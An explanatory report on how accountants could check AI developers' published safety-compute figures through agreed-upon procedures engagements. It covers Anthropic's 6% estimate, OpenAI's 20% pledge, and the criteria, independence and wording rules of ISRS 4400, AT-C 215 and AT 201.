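# Agreed-upon procedures reports on AI developers' safety spending figures

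## Safety spending claims and the kinds of report an accountant can give

An agreed-upon procedures (AUP) report lists the specific checks a client asked an accountant to do and what each check found. The accountant gives no opinion on the figure being checked. A typical check is to add up a column of the ledger and compare the total with the one the client published, or to pick 25 invoices and look for a payment matching each. Research funders use such reports to check the costs that grant holders claim. An AI developer could commission one on the figures it publishes about its safety work.

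"AI safety" is a loose term for work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. It ranges from research on whether a model will follow its developer's intentions to filters that block dangerous requests. Developers sometimes describe their safety effort in money or staff, and sometimes as a share of compute, the processing time of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The developer decides what counts as safety, calculates the figure and publishes it, and outsiders rarely see the underlying records.

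### Anthropic's 6% estimate

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an unusually specific figure of this kind. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development (R&D) compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. The estimate appeared in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post with three sets of numbers covering how much AI R&D AI systems now do themselves, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and where its compute goes. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that the post came out days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown.

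The denominator is R&D compute, which excludes compute used to serve customers, so safety research's share of all Anthropic's compute would be lower. The figure covers a single week, or eight days if both end dates count, and a large training run starting or finishing in that week could change the percentage even if the safety teams' work stayed the same.

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (IT Home), Anthropic's numerator also excludes work that improves a model's abilities and its safety at the same time. It leaves out a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse, as well. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative for these reasons. It also cautions that the share is a poor guide to its total effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier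 model. This seems right, and it matters for anyone who wants to read the 6% as a budget, since work such as reading model transcripts can cost a lot in salaries while using almost no compute.

Press accounts disagree about what another number in the same post measures. IT之家 reports that safety's share rises to about 12% when only R&D carried out by AI systems is counted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives 12% as the share of all AI R&D compute that went to AI-driven work. On the first reading, AI-driven work used at most about half of R&D compute, since 12% of any larger portion would exceed the 6% that safety received in total. On the second, it used about an eighth. EconoTimes also mentions that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, which makes the second reading a little more natural,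 but a reader who knows only the percentage can't tell which is right.

Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes. According to IT之家, it acknowledges that comparisons between developers still need common methods and independent verification, and it plans to bring in outside evaluators. It also argues, in a passage Wheatley quotes, that "compute is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". This is plausible for the quantity of compute, because chips are physical objects that draw power and the software that assigns jobs to them keeps logs. The purpose of a job is harder to verify because no meter records it. A person or a model has to read a description of the job and decide whether "safety" is the right label.

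### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known earlier figure was a promise by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2023 it announced a team named Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date to this work over four years. Because the 20% was based on what OpenAI held or had on order in mid-2023, the promised compute would become a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more chips.

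By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had at times struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Its sources also described confusion over whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first with most of it in the final year.

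An accountant with full access to OpenAI's job logs that May could have reported how many chip-hours the team had used. The logs alone could not have shown whether that amount kept the promise, and on the third reading there was no answer yet, because the four years would not end until 2027. Poor access to records was part of the problem for outsiders, but even full access would not have supplied the method of calculation that the pledge lacked.

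### Opinions, conclusions and findings

Interest in outside checks on such numbers grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute, for example how much goes to AI R&D, safety R&D and serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* how a company might log and classify its workloads, publish the totals and have an auditor check them. Companies also talk about outside proof. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), a yearly self-assessment against its charter, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith.

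Accountants use the word "verify" with some care, because a layperson might apply it to several of the services they offer. These services divide mainly into assurance engagements and everything else. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner (the accountant or firm that does the work and signs the report) gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion about a piece of information, measured against criteria. Here the information would be the developer's statement that safety work took 6% of R&D compute, and the criteria would be the rules for calculating that share.

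The higher level is reasonable assurance. An audit of a company's annual accounts provides it, and American accountants call the equivalent work on other information an examination. The practitioner studies how the developer produces the figure, identifies where errors large enough to matter to a reader could occur, and tests those places until the risk of a wrong conclusion is low. The report on the 6% figure might end with, "In our opinion, the developer's statement complies, in all material respects, with the stated criteria." "Material" means large enough to affect a reader's decisions, and the threshold would be low for a share this small. If jobs that used 1% of R&D compute are mislabeled, the safety figure is off by a sixth.

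A review provides limited assurance and takes less work than an audit. The practitioner mainly questions staff and makes comparisons that would reveal odd numbers, then follows up on anything that looks wrong. The conclusion is worded negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the statement does not comply, in all material respects, with the stated criteria." This conclusion is weaker than an audit opinion, but it still covers the statement as a whole, and the practitioner is responsible for it.

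An agreed-upon procedures (AUP) report gives no opinion or conclusion. The international rules for AUP engagements are in *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400 (Revised), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The United States has its own standards. Under ISRS 4400 (Revised), the practitioner and the engaging party (whoever hires the practitioner) agree on the procedures, and the engaging party acknowledges that they are appropriate for the purpose. The practitioner carries them out and reports the findings, which the IAASB defines as factual results that someone else could objectively verify. This definition excludes opinions, conclusions and recommendations. The subject may be financial or non-financial, so the procedures can cover chip-hours as well as dollars.

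For Anthropic's figure, an entry in such a report might read: "We divided the chip-hours labelled 'safety' in the job log for 13 to 20 July 2026 by the total R&D chip-hours in the same log. The result was 6.0%." The report would also state that the practitioner expresses no opinion or assurance conclusion. The entry would be true if the division was correct, even if half the safety labels were plainly wrong. The practitioner would check the labels only if the agreed procedures included doing so.

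In an audit or a review, the practitioner decides what to test and how much, and is responsible for the conclusion. In an AUP engagement, the engaging party takes responsibility for whether the procedures suit the purpose, and the intended users, the people the practitioner expects to read the report, draw their own conclusions. If the developer is the engaging party, it has a say in the procedures even though it has the most interest in a favourable result. Whoever engages the practitioner, the developer is the responsible party, meaning that it answers for the spending figures. According to the IAASB, the practitioner contributes by complying with professional and ethical standards and clearly describing what was done and found.

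The compute proposals seem to ask for something closer to assurance. Lifland divides verification into confirming that the compute auditors can see is allocated as claimed, and confirming that the company uses no compute they can't see. The second task requires searching for hidden compute that may not exist, and a fixed list of checks is poorly suited to that. A practitioner could compare a job log with the company's list of data centres and report that they agree, without noticing a data centre missing from both.

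One item in Dean and Larsen's scheme is closer to the AUP model. They want each disclosure to describe, say, 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work, picked at random and weighted by the compute each used. Readers could then judge whether the labels are fair. An accountant could draw the sample and report what the project records contain without deciding what counts as safety research.

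### Suitable criteria

An accountant can give assurance only where there are suitable criteria, which are benchmarks for measuring the subject. ISAE 3000 (Revised), the IAASB's general standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information, lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change those decisions. Reliable criteria allow different practitioners in similar circumstances to reach similar measurements. Neutral criteria do not bias the result, and understandable criteria produce information that the users can follow.

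The accounting rules supply all this for a company's accounts, but neither the international nor the American standards do so for AI safety. Both have rules for research and development costs in general, but no category for the part spent on safety. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, does not define safety spending either. Outside analysts have little information. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, breaks down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, into R&D compute, other compute, staffing and other costs. The breakdown has no safety category, and the group could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

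A hypothetical disclosure in Dean and Larsen shows how much the choice of definition matters. Their imaginary company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D, meaning work that makes its models more able, and 4% on non-capabilities R&D. Another 4% runs safeguard classifiers, 19% serves customers, 2% serves customers in sessions later used for training, and 7% sits idle. If all the non-capabilities R&D is generously counted as safety research, the company could publish any of the following as its "safety share".

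| What counts as safety | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities R&D | All compute | 4.0% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | R&D compute | 5.9% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and classifiers | All compute | 8.0% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and classifiers | R&D compute plus classifiers | 11.1% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and a tenth of capabilities R&D | R&D compute | 15.3% |

Every row describes the same chips doing the same jobs. The second row's figure is calculated much like Anthropic's estimate and happens to be almost the same. The last row assumes that a tenth of the capabilities work also improves safety and that the company counts that tenth as safety work.

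The last row causes most of the difficulty, because so much work affects both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something its user did not want, and also makes it a better product. Research into why a model reasons badly can help its developer catch deception or raise its test scores. Anthropic left such work out of its safety figure. Dean and Larsen similarly count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, whatever it does for safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. A developer could also defend splitting mixed projects in half, or counting each by its main purpose, and its safety percentage could then be several times higher.

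Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, make one of the more careful attempts to distinguish capabilities work from other work. They want a standardised definition that could support a limit on the compute used to make AI more capable. One requirement, close to the accountants' idea of reliability, is that reasonable experts should largely agree on how the definition classifies an activity, even where they disagree about how useful that activity is for capabilities. Another is that the definition should still work when companies reframe their work to escape the "capabilities" label. They note that a definition counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all their requirements.

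Westover and Sheffield's proposal is sensible for its purpose, but it would be a poor measure of safety spending. They would rather label harmless work "capabilities" than label capabilities work as something else. That is prudent for a speed limit, but in a safety budget it would lower the figure whenever there was doubt, which is hard to reconcile with neutrality. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, and Anthropic says safety research tends to use little compute. The measure would therefore also do badly on completeness, since it might omit much of what readers of a safety budget want to know about. They also say their proposal is not a perfect test of whether an activity ends up improving capabilities, because the boundaries are too fuzzy for one.

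Even with a settled definition, measurement error could be larger than a small safety share. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, and that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points of total compute, the error is larger than all the non-capabilities R&D in their own example. That may be tolerable for checking that capabilities work has fallen from two thirds of compute to a fifth, but it is too large to determine whether a safety share is 4% or 8%.

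Assurance could still become possible, because criteria don't have to come from a law or a standard-setter. A developer may write its own, and a practitioner may accept them if they have the five characteristics and the report's readers can see them. For a safety share, that would take a published rule covering mixed projects, idle chips, classifiers and the conversion between different types of chip, detailed enough that two people sorting the same week's jobs would nearly always agree. Anthropic's list of exclusions is a start on such a rule. The practitioner would also have to be satisfied that the rule was neutral, and a cautious firm might well decline to accept that while researchers in the field openly disagree about where safety work ends.

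In an AUP engagement, the practitioner makes no such judgement. The practitioner can take a sample of jobs and compare each job's label with the developer's classification rule, which is its written rule for deciding which costs or computing jobs count as safety work. If a label does not follow the rule, the practitioner reports an exception, meaning a finding that differs from what the procedure compared it with. Readers decide for themselves whether the rule is a good one.

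## Which standard applies and what it asks for in place of criteria

Three standards could govern an AUP report on a safety spending figure, and only one still has a condition about criteria. That one is AT 201, an older standard kept by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) removed such a condition from its own standard, AT-C 215, in 2019. The international standard, ISRS 4400 (Revised), has none.

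Before accepting an engagement under ISRS 4400 (Revised), the practitioner must understand its purpose and have the engaging party acknowledge that the procedures suit that purpose. The practitioner must also expect to get the necessary information, be able to describe the procedures and findings clearly and objectively, and have no reason to expect a breach of the ethical rules. The IAASB sets no condition on how the responsible party defined the figure.

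The PCAOB's *AT Section 201, Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* has a longer list. The report is for named users, known as specified parties, who must agree to the procedures and take responsibility for whether the procedures are sufficient. They and the practitioner must also agree on the criteria for determining the findings. The subject of the procedures must allow reasonably consistent measurement, and the procedures must be likely to produce reasonably consistent findings.

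| | ISRS 4400 (Revised) | AT-C 215 (current) | AT 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | IAASB | AICPA | PCAOB, using a 2001 AICPA text |
| In force for | Terms agreed from 1 January 2022 | Reports dated from 15 July 2021 | Engagements under PCAOB standards since 2003 |
| Suitable criteria | No condition | No condition | Necessary for the subject of each procedure |
| Written assertion that the figure follows the criteria | No condition | Optional | Generally optional |
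| Who must accept the procedures | Engaging party | Engaging party, in writing | Every specified party |
| Who must take responsibility for their sufficiency | No such condition | No such condition | Every specified party |
| Independence of the practitioner | Only if another rule or the contract demands it | Necessary, with a narrow legal exception | Necessary |
| Who may use the report | Anyone, unless the practitioner restricts it | Anyone, unless the practitioner restricts it | Specified parties only |

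### Why the AICPA and the IAASB changed their rules

The AICPA rewrote AT-C 215 through its Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements (SSAE) No. 19. EY's briefing *AICPA allows agreed-upon procedures engagements to be performed in more situations* (2019) describes four conditions that the new standard removed. Previously, the information under examination had to follow suitable criteria, and the practitioner had to ask the responsible party for a written assertion that it did. Each specified party also had to take responsibility for the sufficiency of the procedures, and only the specified parties could use the report.

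An AI developer would have struggled to meet these requirements. It could have asserted that its safety share followed its own classification rule, but the practitioner would first have had to accept the rule as suitable. The developer also couldn't have collected signatures from everyone who might read a figure published on its website.

The AICPA was responding to companies that wanted to show an accountant's findings to a wide audience. According to EY, a company that could not meet the old conditions had to go without an accountant, buy a consulting report that only it could use, or pay for an examination, which takes more work and costs more. Grant Thornton, another large firm, adds that procedures can change while the work is under way, or new users can join, and either could make it unclear again who had taken responsibility for what.

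EY describes several engagements that the new rules were meant to allow. A large company could publish findings on its progress towards diversity goals in hiring and address them to all its employees. An accountant could watch a lottery draw, a union election or the selection of a winning bid and report what happened. A company could also commission procedures on its environmental measures before deciding whether those measures followed the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines, a widely used framework for sustainability reports. The Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) gives the example of a landlord who wants to send tenants an accountant's findings on shared maintenance costs. Under the old rules the tenants could use the report only if they agreed in advance that the procedures were sufficient, but now only the landlord has to agree.

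These examples mostly concern the size of the audience or the timing of the work, and none involves a serious dispute about what the number means. A report on safety spending would fit the new rules, but it would rely more heavily on the absence of a criteria requirement than any engagement EY describes.

The AICPA also wanted to move closer to the international standard, which the IAASB was revising at the same time. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, supported the move and said it was reasonable to stop requesting an assertion when the practitioner reports directly on the subject matter.

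The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2020) explains why the international standard, ISRS 4400, was revised. The previous version was more than 20 years old, and its title referred only to financial information. Demand had grown, particularly from funders who wanted to know how recipients had used their grants, and practitioners were also applying procedures to non-financial subjects. The old standard restricted each report to the parties that had agreed to the procedures, because outsiders might misread the results. Some took this to mean only those who had signed the engagement letter, but regulators and funders who had not signed it often needed the report.

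The revision tightened the international rules by setting conditions for accepting an engagement. The old standard had none, so the acknowledgement by the engaging party and the requirement for clear wording were both new. The IAASB published a draft in 2018, received 52 responses and approved the final text in December 2019, with 17 of the 18 members present voting in favour.

The American standard, AT-C 215, may change again. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes drafts that the AICPA published in February and March 2026. The drafts mainly concern examinations, reviews and sustainability information, but they include consequential amendments to AT-C 215. If the AICPA adopts them, they will apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029.

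### How far AT 201's criteria test reaches

AT 201's test of criteria comes from the PCAOB's *AT Section 101, Attest Engagements*, the general standard for this family of services. Under AT 101, suitable criteria are objective, measurable, complete and relevant. These four attributes overlap heavily with the five in ISAE 3000 (Revised). The test is no less strict for an AUP engagement than for an examination. If criteria are so vague or subjective that competent people could not ordinarily get similar measurements, the practitioner should not perform the engagement.

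The test applies to the specific subject of each procedure, so it does not necessarily rule out a report on safety spending. Suppose the practitioner adds up the chip-hours labelled "safety" in a job log and compares the total with the developer's published total. The criterion is that the two numbers match, which the practitioner can check without a definition of AI safety. Comparing job labels with the developer's classification rule is more difficult, because the rule becomes the criterion. The practitioner would have to consider whether it was precise and free from bias, which is much the same judgement that makes an assurance engagement hard to accept. A procedure to determine whether each job "really is" safety research would almost certainly fail the test.

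A developer may still write its own criteria under AT 101, and two companies may choose different criteria for the same thing. In the PCAOB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. Both could be suitable. Similarly, one AI developer could count safety classifiers and another could leave them out, provided that each rule met the test, but readers could not then compare the two results directly.

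The bigger obstacle is the audience. Under AT 201, the practitioner would ordinarily contact every specified party and get its agreement to the procedures. Where that isn't possible, the practitioner can compare the procedures with the party's written requirements, talk to its representatives or read the relevant contracts. The practitioner should not issue a report unless the specified parties agree to the procedures and take responsibility for their sufficiency. A bank lending to an AI developer could meet these terms, but the general public could not, so an AT 201 report would be of little use for supporting a figure in a press release.

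### Which standard a US developer would use

A developer that hired a US accounting firm would very probably receive a report under AT-C 215, whether or not its shares were listed. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), the trade body for auditors of US public companies, told the PCAOB in a letter that the AICPA's code of conduct requires members to follow its attestation standards, with limited exceptions. It also said that firms use the PCAOB's interim attestation standards, including AT 201, only when a regulator or similar body requires them to, and that they then normally have to follow the AICPA's standards as well. Firms therefore have little reason to use the PCAOB's standards voluntarily.

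The Center for Audit Quality could identify AUP work under AT 201 only in connection with brokers' membership of the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when a brokerage fails. Practitioners check either the broker's claim to be exempt or the calculation of what it owes. By contrast, 3,331 firms in the AICPA's peer review programme reported doing AUP engagements under AICPA standards, compared with 855 for examinations and 400 for reviews. AUP work is routine for American accountants, though AI safety would be an unusual subject.

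If the developer prepared to go public, PCAOB standards would govern the audit of the accounts in its prospectus. A safety share is not part of those accounts, so the firm would still use AT-C 215 unless a regulator demanded a report under AT 201. The banks selling the stock might separately ask the auditor for a comfort letter, to help show that they checked the prospectus with care. The PCAOB covers such letters in a different standard, AS 6101, and excludes them from AT 201.

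Listed companies follow the same pattern when they obtain outside checks of environmental and social data. The Center for Audit Quality found 43 S&P 500 companies that had obtained assurance on such data from public company auditors. In 35 cases, the auditor was a US firm using AICPA standards alone. Four companies used non-US firms working under ISAE 3000, one US firm applied both sets of standards, and the Center could not identify the standard in the other three cases. These were assurance engagements, not agreed-upon procedures, but they suggest that being listed does not by itself bring a voluntary report on non-financial figures under PCAOB standards.

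ISRS 4400 (Revised) would be the likely choice if the developer hired a firm in a country that follows the IAASB's standards, or if a funder specified it. A US company with a research laboratory abroad might therefore receive reports under two standards on parts of the same budget.

AT 201 has hardly changed since the AICPA wrote it. The PCAOB adopted it as an interim measure in April 2003, and its only amendments since, from 2016, update references to other standards and details of how the practitioner signs off. According to the PCAOB's *Attestation Standards Update*, staff began considering in 2022 whether to amend, merge or drop the interim attestation standards. The Center for Audit Quality replied that the PCAOB need not make updates a priority because firms rarely used the standards. An earlier PCAOB agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, and Rulemaking Projects*, nevertheless scheduled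 a proposal for 2025.

The PCAOB's leadership then changed. The new leaders dropped almost every pending project in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). The current agenda, in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, has no attestation project. According to a note there, the remaining interim standards stay in force substantially as adopted.

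The PCAOB will delete three paragraphs of AT 101 on 15 December 2026, when a new quality control standard takes effect. Those paragraphs deal with compliance and quality control in accounting firms, so the criteria test will not change. The Federal Register (2025) lists AT 101, but not AT 201, among the standards amended alongside the new one.

### Independence

For accountants, independence means freedom from ties that could sway their work or appear to, such as owning shares in the client or helping to run it. The international and American rules differ on whether an AUP engagement requires independence.

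The international code of ethics requires every practitioner to be objective, which means not letting bias, conflicts of interest or pressure from others compromise professional judgement. It does not require independence for AUP work, but a national code, a law or the terms of a grant may, and the practitioner and the engaging party can also agree to require it in the contract. The IAASB suggests considering such an agreement when the same firm audits the client's accounts, because readers may assume that the auditor is independent for the AUP work too.

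Respondents to the IAASB's consultation largely supported leaving independence optional. Some also objected to making practitioners state in the report that they were not independent, partly because they thought this would make the findings seem less valuable. The Public Interest Oversight Board, which supervises the IAASB's work, thought readers would benefit from knowing whether the practitioner was independent even when independence was not required. Under the final standard, the practitioner either names the independence rules that applied and confirms compliance, or states that none applied.

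The IAASB defended this by arguing that, without independence rules for AUP engagements, practitioners have no standard for judging whether they are independent. This is only partly convincing, because the IAASB itself proposes the rules for financial audits as a suitable choice when the firm is also the auditor, and a practitioner could use them as a benchmark in other cases. Currently, someone reading an ISRS 4400 report on a developer's safety share might learn that no independence rules applied and still not know whether the firm had a financial interest in the developer.

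American standards class AUP engagements as attestation, together with examinations and reviews. The general AICPA rules for attestation require independence unless a law or regulation obliges the accountant to accept the work. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's code relaxes this requirement for AUP engagements, so the practitioner need be independent only of the responsible party. For a safety spending report, that is the developer, the party that matters most. AT 201 also requires independence.

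SSAE No. 19 explicitly allows practitioners to help design the procedures, which raised a new worry that an accountant who writes the checks and then performs them might be reviewing their own work or doing the job of the client's managers. The AICPA's ethics division concluded that there was no real threat, because the engaging party must also agree to the procedures and acknowledge that they are appropriate. This is a fair answer to the question of who is responsible for the design, but the engaging party's agreement does little to protect outsiders when that party is the developer whose figures are being checked.

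Under these rules, the developer can still pay the practitioner's fee. Independence reduces the risk that the practitioner will slant the findings, but it does not affect whether the developer asked for the right checks.

### What takes the place of criteria

In place of the suitable criteria used in an assurance engagement, ISRS 4400 (Revised) and the current AT-C 215 rely mainly on the engaging party's acknowledgement and on wording precise enough for another practitioner to repeat the work and get an equivalent result.

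Precise wording preserves two of the five characteristics of suitable criteria, reliability and understandability, in each procedure. The IAASB gives "review cost allocations to determine if they are reasonable" as a procedure that would probably be unacceptable. "Review" could suggest limited assurance, and people disagree about what is reasonable. Verbs such as "compare", "inspect" and "recalculate" are usually safer, as long as the practitioner also specifies what is compared with what.

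The same discipline applies to findings. In an example from the PCAOB, an accountant compares a chart of street-paving statistics with contractors' certificates. The accountant should report how many more blocks the chart shows, rather than that the two figures were approximately equal. Similarly, if a developer published a safety share of 6.0% and a practitioner calculated 5.6% from the log, the practitioner would report 5.6% and leave readers to decide whether the gap mattered.

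Precise wording does not make procedures relevant or complete, since a practitioner can clearly describe a pointless check. The engaging party's acknowledgement is meant to address relevance and completeness, on the assumption that whoever commissions the work knows its purpose. Neutrality is the least protected, although a practitioner who knows that the procedures are inappropriate for the purpose must decline the engagement, and the IAASB's guidance mentions procedures chosen to bias readers as one warning sign.

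An obvious objection is that a company can choose its own examination. A developer that labels spending as safety too generously could ask only for arithmetic checks and publish a report with no exceptions. It also has a large say in the engagement's stated purpose, which the practitioner uses to judge whether the procedures are appropriate. Arithmetic checks would be a poor way to help readers "assess the company's investment in safety", but they would be entirely appropriate if the purpose were to help readers "confirm the calculation of the published percentage". During the IAASB's consultation, some respondents wanted practitioners to establish that each engagement had a rational purpose. The IAASB agreed with the idea but avoided the term "rational purpose" because it associated the term with assurance. It put elements of the idea into guidance instead of creating a separate requirement.

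The standard-setters' reasons are a good answer to this objection for some engagements. When a regulator or a funder hires the practitioner, it both chooses the checks and relies on them, and it wants to find errors. Even when the company hires the practitioner, a regulator or funder can usually refuse a report that omits something important. Requiring signatures from every reader would add cost but little protection.

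Their reasons are weaker for a safety figure aimed at the public, because the developer is both the engaging party and the responsible party, and readers have no contract that lets them demand better procedures. To address this, the AICPA requires the report to warn that the procedures may not meet every reader's needs and that readers must decide whether they are appropriate. The warning is useful to a careful reader, but it doesn't let anyone outside the company add a check.

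The old American rules would not have given the public that power either. They would have restricted the report to specified parties, so outsiders could not properly have relied on it. A public AUP report at least shows which checks the developer chose, and researchers who know the field can point out what is missing. These researchers may also be better able than an accountant to judge a definition of safety research.

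A developer that wanted to meet the objection could let outsiders help choose the procedures. Under ISRS 4400 (Revised), intended users may agree to the procedures alongside the engaging party, and the practitioner can ask the developer to send them a draft or discuss it with their representatives. Some accountants have their own reasons to prefer this. CAMICO, which insures accounting firms against liability claims, offers a template letter for SSAE No. 19 engagements in which intended users still sign to confirm that the procedures are sufficient and appropriate. The template also limits the report to specified parties, so it would not suit a public disclosure. But a developer could ask a few safety researchers or a regulator to approve the procedures and still publish the findings. Neither ISRS 4400 (Revised) nor AT-C 215 requires the developer to seek such approval.

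## Deciding whether the engagement can be accepted

The practitioner has to decide whether to take the work before anyone settles the procedures, and most of the judgement in an AUP engagement is needed at this stage. According to the IAASB, the checks themselves require only limited judgement because the parties have already agreed what the practitioner will do. Accountants who commented on the draft standard told the IAASB much the same, but added that some judgement is always needed, especially at acceptance. An accountant who thinks a set of checks on a safety budget is badly designed should therefore object before starting work.

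Paragraphs 21 and 22 of ISRS 4400 (Revised) contain the conditions, and the practitioner needs all of them.

| Condition | What it involves for a safety spending figure |
|---|---|
| The practitioner understands the purpose and knows of nothing that makes the procedures inappropriate for it | Whether readers should learn that the arithmetic is right, that the labels follow a rule, or something more ambitious |
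| The engaging party acknowledges that the procedures are appropriate | Who signs, and for what stated purpose |
| The practitioner expects to get the necessary information | Whether the ledgers, job logs and project records exist, and whether the developer will open them |
| The practitioner can describe procedures and findings objectively, in clear terms that do not mislead or allow different readings | What "safety" means in each procedure |
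| The practitioner has no reason to expect a breach of ethical rules | Whether anything would bias the practitioner, such as pressure from the developer |
| The practitioner has no reason to expect a breach of any independence rules that apply | Whether the firm has other ties to the developer |

The engaging party's acknowledgement is the easiest condition to meet, since it takes only a signature. The same conditions apply to any procedure that the parties add or change later. If the partner in charge learns something during the work that would have led the firm to refuse the engagement, the partner must tell the firm promptly. For example, the partner might learn that staff added most of the safety labels the night before the practitioner arrived.

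### Warning signs

Practitioners must decline procedures they already know are unsuitable, but they need not look for problems. The IAASB gives three examples of what might alert a practitioner: someone has chosen the procedures to bias readers' decisions, the subject matter is unreliable, or an assurance engagement or advisory service might be more useful.

Biased procedures can look ordinary. Suppose a developer asks the practitioner to search the jobs labelled "capabilities" for mislabelled safety work, but not to search the jobs labelled "safety" for mislabelled capabilities work. Every exception would then raise the safety share. A developer could also pick the week in which its safety team ran its largest experiment. The IAASB's example refers to procedures "intended" to bias readers, and intention is hard to prove. But the examples are only guidance, and a one-sided search informs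 readers poorly whatever the developer's motive, so a practitioner could reasonably refuse it without accusing the developer of bad intent.

A developer could also use changes during the work to avoid an awkward finding. The IAASB recognises that the parties may revise procedures as new information emerges, provided they agree the new terms. A developer that hears of early problems with its labels might ask to drop the label check. The report must include the findings from every procedure performed, so the developer should not be able to delete an awkward result. The protection is weaker if the practitioner has not yet done the check, because the practitioner may disclose in the report that a planned procedure was not performed, and why, but does not have to. It would be sensible to promise that disclosure in the engagement letter.

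Whether unreliable records justify refusing the engagement depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to tell the public that a published total matches the job log, and the practitioner knows that the log omits a data centre, the match would be worthless and possibly misleading. If a regulator wants to know how many safety labels lack any supporting record, weak records are the reason for doing the work. Labels can also become unreliable without explicit deception, and Dean and Larsen warn that a company can misclassify capabilities work in this way once it has a target to meet.

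Many people who ask for an outside check on a safety budget want to know whether the number is right, so assurance may be more useful to them than agreed-upon procedures. Dean and Larsen, for instance, want each disclosure to include an estimated error rate and an account of discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. An accountant can report the error rate in a defined sample as a finding, but a statement about the error in the whole disclosure comes close to a conclusion. The IAASB advises practitioners to consider suggesting assurance where the AUP conditions are not met, but for a safety figure, the lack of suitable criteria may rule out assurance too.

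The practitioner could then decline the engagement or propose a narrower purpose that specific checks would serve. A developer with no written rule might do better to pay for advice on writing one first. It should probably get that advice from another firm, since an accountant who helped write the rule might be slow to notice that it is unworkable.

### Access to records, and permission to describe them

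For a figure in dollars, the practitioner would need the ledger, payroll records and invoices. For a share of compute, chip-hours alone would let the practitioner recalculate the share but not check the jobs' labels. Dean and Larsen want each R&D entry in a company's log to record the job's owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and datasets, with links to the agent that started the job and to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. Agents now launch jobs themselves, so someone trying to establish a job's purpose may have to follow several links back to a person's instruction.

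An outsider can have good access and still be unable to publish much of what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems and their risks, was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help its competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended heavily on that material.

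An AUP report could not be redacted on that scale. METR was publishing its own judgement, which has some value to a reader who trusts METR, even without the evidence. An AUP report contains no such judgement, and the practitioner must describe every procedure and finding, including the details of exceptions. Where this would reveal confidential information, the IAASB suggests consulting colleagues or a professional body, or taking legal advice. The practitioner can also consider restricting who may receive the report, but this would defeat the purpose if the developer wanted to support a public claim.

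The parties should therefore agree before acceptance on what the report may disclose. Most findings lose little if code numbers replace project names and percentages replace chip-hours. Anthropic says it will give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. An accountant with the same access could easily meet the information condition, but would still need the company's permission to describe the exceptions.

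### Choosing words for the procedures

The IAASB lists eight verbs that may be acceptable in a procedure: confirm, compare, agree, trace, inspect, inquire, recalculate and observe. All eight describe actions that a second person could repeat. Accountants "agree" one number to another by establishing that they match, and "trace" an item by following it from one record to another.

Several terms are doubtful in an agreed-upon procedures engagement. "Audit", "review", "opinion" and "present fairly" belong to assurance. "We certify", "we verify" and "we have ensured" imply a conclusion when the practitioner applies them to findings. "Material" and "significant" mean different things to different readers. "Discuss", "evaluate", "test", "analyse" and "examine" are too vague unless the practitioner specifies what the work is and how much they will do.

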